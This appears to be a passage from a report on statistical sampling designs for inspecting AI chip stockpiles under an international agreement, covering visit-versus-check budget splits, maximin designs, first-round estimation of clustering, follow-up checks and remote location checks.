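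Deutsch and colleagues, however, cite a model by Haphuriwat and others in which inspecting only some sites or shipments can deter violations in theory but may not in practice. The model suggests that 100 percent inspection is likely to be needed unless the inspector can retaliate severely. A government might value a secret training run far more than the chips' resale price, and an inspectorate can't fine it as it could fine a company. The government's main risk would be other countries' response, such as imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement.

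The timing of a discovery matters too. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) models inspections of facilities that store many identical items, where the inspector must detect a violation within a critical time. If chip inspectors spread 198 visits evenly over a year, they would make about 50 in the first three months. Their chance of finding one of ten emptied facilities in that time would be about 40 percent, compared with 86 percent over the whole year (own arithmetic). If the operator needed the chips for only a three-month training run, inspectors would probably discover the diversion too late to stop it.

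## How should the split be set in practice?

At the running example's prices, inspectors who don't know how strongly missing chips cluster should start with 20 to 25 checks at each facility. They can revise that number after a first round of visits, but they will learn more from that round about how many facilities they need to visit than about how many chips to check at each.

### Choosing a split without knowing ρ

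The formula for the best number of checks needs a value of ρ, and the known diversion cases fit almost any value. Suppose inspectors think that ρ lies between 0.05 and 0.5. The formula gives 44 checks per facility at the low end and ten at the high end. The table shows how far the variance of the estimated loss would be above its minimum for each true value of ρ (own arithmetic):

| Checks per facility | True ρ = 0.05 | True ρ = 0.2 | True ρ = 0.5 |
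|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (best for 0.5) | 55% | 7% | 0% |
| 20 (best for 0.2) | 13% | 0% | 4% |
| 25 | 7% | 1% | 7% |
| 44 (best for 0.05) | 0% | 9% | 22% |

Measured in chips, making too few checks is about as bad as making too many, though it looks worse here. If 10,000 chips are missing, planning for 0.5 when the true value is 0.05 raises the typical error from about 2,300 chips to 2,800. The opposite mistake raises it from about 5,500 to 6,000 (own arithmetic).

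Medical researchers have the same problem in cluster-randomized trials, in which everyone at a clinic or school receives the same treatment. They have to decide how many patients to enroll at each clinic before they know how alike those patients are. Korendijk, Moerbeek and Maas (2010), in *The robustness of designs for trials with nested data*, found that a trial keeps at least 90 percent of its possible efficiency unless researchers underestimate ρ by more than 75 percent or overestimate it by more than 175 percent. If the true ρ is 0.2, any guess from 0.05 to 0.55 meets that 90 percent threshold. This is consistent with the running example, where a guess of either 0.05 or 0.55 would raise the variance by about 9 percent (own arithmetic).

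Inspectors can also choose the number of checks that keeps the largest possible loss of efficiency as small as it can be. Statisticians call this a maximin design. Van Breukelen and Candel (2021), in *Maximin design of cluster randomized trials with heterogeneous costs and variances*, give a formula for it. Let g(ρ) be the lowest variance that any split can achieve, leaving out the budget and σ², which affect every split equally:

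g(ρ) = [√(ρ × c_v) + √((1 − ρ) × c_s)]²

A plan with m checks loses nothing if ρ has the value for which m is best, and it loses more the further ρ is from that value in either direction. The largest loss is therefore at one end of the range. Changing m to reduce the loss at one end increases it at the other, so the best compromise makes the two losses equal:

[1 + (m − 1)ρ_low] / g(ρ_low) = [1 + (m − 1)ρ_high] / g(ρ_high)

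Solving for m gives

m = [(1 − ρ_low) × g(ρ_high) − (1 − ρ_high) × g(ρ_low)] / [ρ_high × g(ρ_low) − ρ_low × g(ρ_high)]

For a range of 0.05 to 0.5, g is about 309 at the low end and 1,815 at the high end, and m is about 25. Other ranges give different answers (own arithmetic):

| Range of ρ | Checks per facility | Variance above the minimum at either end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 25 | 7% |
| 0.05 to 1 | 18 | 18% |
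| 0.01 to 0.5 | 42 | 20% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 120 | 83% |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 100% |

The low end of the range affects the answer much more than the high end. Extending the range up to 1 changes the answer from 25 to 18, while extending it down to zero changes it to 120. A ρ of exactly zero would mean that every facility had lost the same share of its chips, which is hard to imagine unless an operator arranged it. Inspectors who include zero to be safe would end up close to the deep plan.

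(Van Breukelen and Candel's formula is for quantities such as blood pressure, whereas a chip is either present or missing. This makes no difference to a single national estimate, because the missing share changes the variance of every split by the same factor. It does matter in trials that compare two treatments with different success rates, for which Wu, Wong and Crespi (2017), in *Maximin Optimal Designs for Cluster Randomized Trials*, worked out separate designs.)

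A more cautious rule is to minimize the worst-case variance, which here means planning for the highest plausible ρ and making ten checks per facility. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, prefer this rule because it guarantees a trial's statistical power over the whole range of ρ. They acknowledge that it may give too much weight to an unlikely scenario and require a large budget. An inspectorate that has promised a certain margin of error can get the same guarantee with 25 checks per facility if it budgets for a ρ of 0.5. This costs about 7 percent more than the cheapest plan for that value (own arithmetic).

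Van Breukelen and Candel (2012), in *Calculating sample sizes for cluster randomized trials*, recommended planning for the middle of the range of ρ. In the running example, the middle is 0.275, which gives 16 checks and a variance up to 23 percent above the minimum. This is worse than the maximin design in the worst case but better on average. For any fixed m, the variance rises linearly with ρ, so the average variance depends only on the average of the ρ values inspectors consider possible. If every value between 0.05 and 0.5 is equally likely, 16 checks give the lowest average variance (own derivation).

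Inspectors who only want to catch a diversion can apply the same reasoning to f, the share of chips missing at a diverting facility. If f could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, about 22 checks per facility would achieve at least 88 percent of the best possible detection per dollar at either extreme (own arithmetic). Inspectors can therefore start with nearly the same number of checks for either aim.

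### When the number of visits is limited

An agreement might cap the number of inspections a year, or an inspectorate might have money but too few inspectors. Suppose inspectors can make only 50 visits. The $600,000 budget then pays for 300 checks at each facility. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is still 2.8 times that of the middle plan, because it can't fall below σ² × ρ / n however many chips inspectors check.

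Fifty visits with 20 checks each cost $180,000. Spending the other $420,000 on 280 more checks per facility would waste most of it, because the extra checks would lower the variance by only 16 percent and the typical error from about 6,900 chips to 6,300 (own arithmetic).

Visiting a few more data centers can greatly reduce the number of checks needed at each. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of a rapid test for an infection in women giving birth. Each hospital using the test needed an expensive rented machine, so the researchers wanted as few hospitals as possible. With seven hospitals in each half of the trial, they would have needed 1,383 women per hospital. With nine, they would have needed 103, and with 15, only 28. They settled on ten hospitals with about 85 women each.

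Hemming and colleagues calculate the minimum number of groups by multiplying ρ by the sample size that would be enough without clustering. Suppose 1 percent of chips are missing and a government wants a typical error of 5,000 chips. It would need 396 independent checks, so with ρ at 0.2 it needs more than 79 visits. Just above that minimum, each additional visit saves a lot of money (own arithmetic):

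| Facilities visited | Checks needed at each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 396 | $1,190,400 |
| 85 | 55 | $395,250 |
| 90 | 30 | $351,000 |
| 100 | 16 | $348,000 |

Inspectors limited to 50 visits can't reach this precision however much they spend. They should tell the government this, and either return the money or spend it on something other than more label scans. For $12,000 per visit, for example, they could run 75 of the $120 powered-on tests described earlier.

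Deeper checks are more useful under a limit if inspectors want to catch small losses. If 2 percent of facilities have each lost 2 percent of their chips, 50 visits have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one of those facilities with 20 checks per visit, and about a 63 percent chance with 300. If those facilities have each lost 20 percent of their chips, the chance is about 63 percent with either 20 or 300 checks (own arithmetic).

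### When inspectors can visit every facility

The choice changes completely if there are few enough facilities to visit them all. The variance formula in *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* has a separate term for each stage:

variance = (1 − n/N) × V_b / n + (1 − m/M) × V_w / (n × m)

V_b measures how much facilities differ in their missing shares, V_w measures how much chips differ within a facility, and M is the number of chips at each facility. When inspectors visit every facility (n = N), the first term is zero because they no longer risk drawing a misleading sample of facilities, even if the facilities differ greatly. They then only have to decide how many chips to check at each one.

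With $600,000 and a best m of 20, inspectors could visit every facility if there were no more than 166. If there were only 100, they should visit all of them and spend the rest of the money on checks, enough for 100 at each. The deep plan would then be the right choice, though it is a poor one for 1,000 facilities when ρ is 0.2 (own arithmetic).

International agreements could create this situation deliberately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. *Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require countries to find their existing AI chips, consolidate them and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the computing power of 16 H100 chips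 outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips inside.

Scher and colleagues don't propose a sample size. Suppose the running example's million chips were split evenly among 20 facilities, and 10,000 had been diverted from one of them. Visiting all 20 would cost $60,000, leaving enough for 900 checks at each. Inspectors would be almost certain to find the diversion, and their estimate of the number of chips diverted would typically be off by about 660, compared with 3,800 under the middle plan with 1,000 facilities (own arithmetic).

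Inspectors would still have to decide how small a loss they want to find. Checking 900 chips at a facility with 50,000 gives them a 95 percent chance of noticing that about 170 are missing. The draft treaty's limit is far lower. To have the same chance of noticing that 17 H100s were missing, they would have to check about 8,100 chips at each facility, at a total cost of $4.9 million (own arithmetic).

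Permanent on-site inspectors might be a better way to do this. They would avoid the visit cost, and at 40 checks a day, each could check 10,000 chips a year. Twenty inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $6 million (own arithmetic).

If a country has a few very large data centers and many small ones, inspectors can visit all the large ones and a random sample of the rest.

### Learning from a first round

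Inspectors can spend part of the budget on a first round, use the results to estimate ρ and the costs, and adjust the split for the remaining visits. Candel and van Breukelen describe medical trials that do this and note that it works only if the trial lasts long enough for researchers to analyze the early results and change the design.

The first round should cover many facilities, so that it probably includes some that divert chips. Suppose inspectors make 20 checks at each of 60 facilities, which they expect to cost $216,000, and get these invented results:

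| Missing chips among 20 checks | Facilities |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 |

In total, 12 of 1,200 chips are missing, or 1 percent. To estimate ρ, inspectors can use analysis of variance, which compares differences between facilities with differences inside them. Let p_i be the share missing in the sample from one facility and p the overall share:

between = m × Σ(p_i − p)² / (n − 1) = 20 × 0.129 / 59 = 0.0437

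within = m × Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / [n × (m − 1)] = 9.3 / 1,140 = 0.0082

ρ = (between − within) / [between + (m − 1) × within] = 0.18

The samples would differ a little by chance even if all the facilities had lost the same share of their chips. The two measures would then be about equal, and the estimate of ρ would be close to zero. Here, the first measure is more than five times the second.

Suppose the first round also shows that a visit actually costs $4,000 and a check $20. With a cost ratio of 200 and a ρ of 0.18, the best m is about 30. The first round has used $264,000, and the remaining $336,000 will cover 73 more visits with 30 checks each. But changing from 20 to 30 checks per visit lowers the variance of the second round's estimate by only about 2 percent (own arithmetic).

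The estimate of ρ is more useful for deciding how large the program should be. With 20 checks per facility and 1 percent of chips missing, getting the typical error down to 2,500 chips takes about 154 visits if ρ is 0.05 and 832 if it is 0.5 (own arithmetic). These figures don't adjust for there being only 1,000 facilities.

Inspectors shouldn't trust a single estimate of ρ too much. The value of 0.18 depends almost entirely on two facilities. If the sample had included an honest facility instead of the one with six missing chips, the estimate would have been 0.10. If the facility with four missing chips had also been replaced, the estimate would have been slightly below zero (own arithmetic). For an estimate below zero, *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* recommends checking everything in each group. Here, an unlucky draw would then lead to 1,000 checks per facility. Until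 inspectors have found several facilities that divert chips, they would do better to keep ρ within the range they started with.

Facilities from the first round should stay in the draw for later rounds. Otherwise, their operators would know that they could remove chips safely.

### When no chips are missing

If inspectors find every chip in place, the measures of variation between and within facilities are both zero, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. A sample with no missing chips contains no information about whether missing chips tend to occur together.

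Even if ten of the 1,000 facilities were empty, 60 random visits would have a 55 percent chance of missing all ten (own arithmetic).

Finding no missing chips in the first round still limits how much diversion is likely. If more than about 4.9 percent of facilities had each lost a fifth of their chips, inspectors would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding a missing one. If each had lost only 2 percent, the limit is much weaker, at about 15 percent of facilities (own arithmetic). Inspectors should keep the same number of checks per facility and use the second round to visit more facilities. They can still update their cost estimates, because they can measure costs whether or not any chips are missing.

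Unrecorded replacements cause a different problem because they can distort the estimate of ρ. In the invented results, suppose the two facilities with one missing chip each can prove that those chips broke. Excluding these two chips raises the estimate from 0.18 to 0.22 (own arithmetic). Inspectors who want to know how diversion clusters should therefore find out why chips are missing before they calculate ρ.

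### Following up a failed check

When inspectors can't find a chip, they should check more chips at that facility before they leave. Eighty more checks cost $2,400, less than the $3,000 for a return visit, and checking immediately gives the operator no time to bring chips back. A return visit might also need political approval. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections need approval by consensus from a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

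Inspectors should set the rule in advance, so that they treat every operator alike. For example, they could make 80 more checks after any unexplained gap and open a full investigation if they find at least two more chips missing. At an honest facility that hasn't recorded a year's replacements (0.45 percent of its chips, at the rate used earlier), the 80 checks would lead to an investigation about 5 percent of the time. They would lead to one about 91 percent of the time at a facility that had lost 5 percent of its chips, and almost always at one that had lost a fifth (own arithmetic).

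The extra checks can badly distort the national estimate. In the invented first round, inspectors would make 80 more checks at each of four facilities. Suppose they find 16 and 24 more missing chips at the two worst and none at the other two. If they pool all the checks, 52 of 1,520 chips are missing, or 3.4 percent, and they estimate a national loss of 34,000 chips instead of 10,000 (own arithmetic). The estimate is too high because inspectors checked the most chips where they already knew some were missing.

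Calculating a share for each facility first and then averaging the shares doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every facility has lost 1 percent of its chips. Twenty checks at each will find a gap at about 18 percent of facilities, usually one chip in 20, which overstates the loss there. The 80 extra checks there correct most of these overestimates. The other 82 percent of facilities get no extra checks, so their recorded loss stays at zero. The average falls to about 0.35 percent, and the national estimate to 3,500 chips (own arithmetic).

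The simplest solution is to keep two sets of records. Inspectors should estimate the national loss and ρ from only the first 20 checks at each randomly chosen facility, and use the extra checks as evidence about that facility. If a failed check leads them to inspect the same owner's other data centers, they should leave those visits out of the national estimate too.

### Using remote checks to decide where to visit

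Inspectors may have some idea where to look before the first visit. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers in known locations, which shows the farthest it could be from each server. The method costs relatively little and gives results almost in real time, but it provides limited information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

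Suppose 20 of the 1,000 facilities have each diverted a fifth of their chips. A remote check flags 60 percent of these facilities and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other 980. That makes 61 flagged facilities, 12 of which have diverted chips. Visiting all 61, with 20 checks at each, costs about $220,000 and leaves enough money for 105 random visits to unflagged facilities.

The table compares this plan with two alternatives. In the last column, the operators who divert chips have learned to fool the remote check, so it flags only honest facilities (own arithmetic):

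| Plan for up to $600,000 | Chance of catching, remote check works | Chance of catching, operators fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit only flagged facilities | Almost 100% | 0% |
| Visit flagged facilities and a random sample of the rest | Almost 100% | 91% |
| Ignore the remote check and visit at random | 96% | 96% |

Random visits protect inspectors against a remote check that doesn't work and help measure how well it works. If inspectors keep finding diversion at facilities that the remote check didn't flag, they will know not to rely on it. Facilities that store chips in boxes should get more random visits, since the remote check can reveal little about them.

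Inspectors must also estimate losses at flagged and unflagged facilities separately when they calculate the national loss. In this example, about 13 of the 166 facilities they visit, or nearly 8 percent, would be diverting chips, although the true share of all 1,000 is 2 percent. To avoid overstating the national loss, they should add the estimated loss at the 61 flagged facilities to an estimate for the other 939 based only on the random visits.
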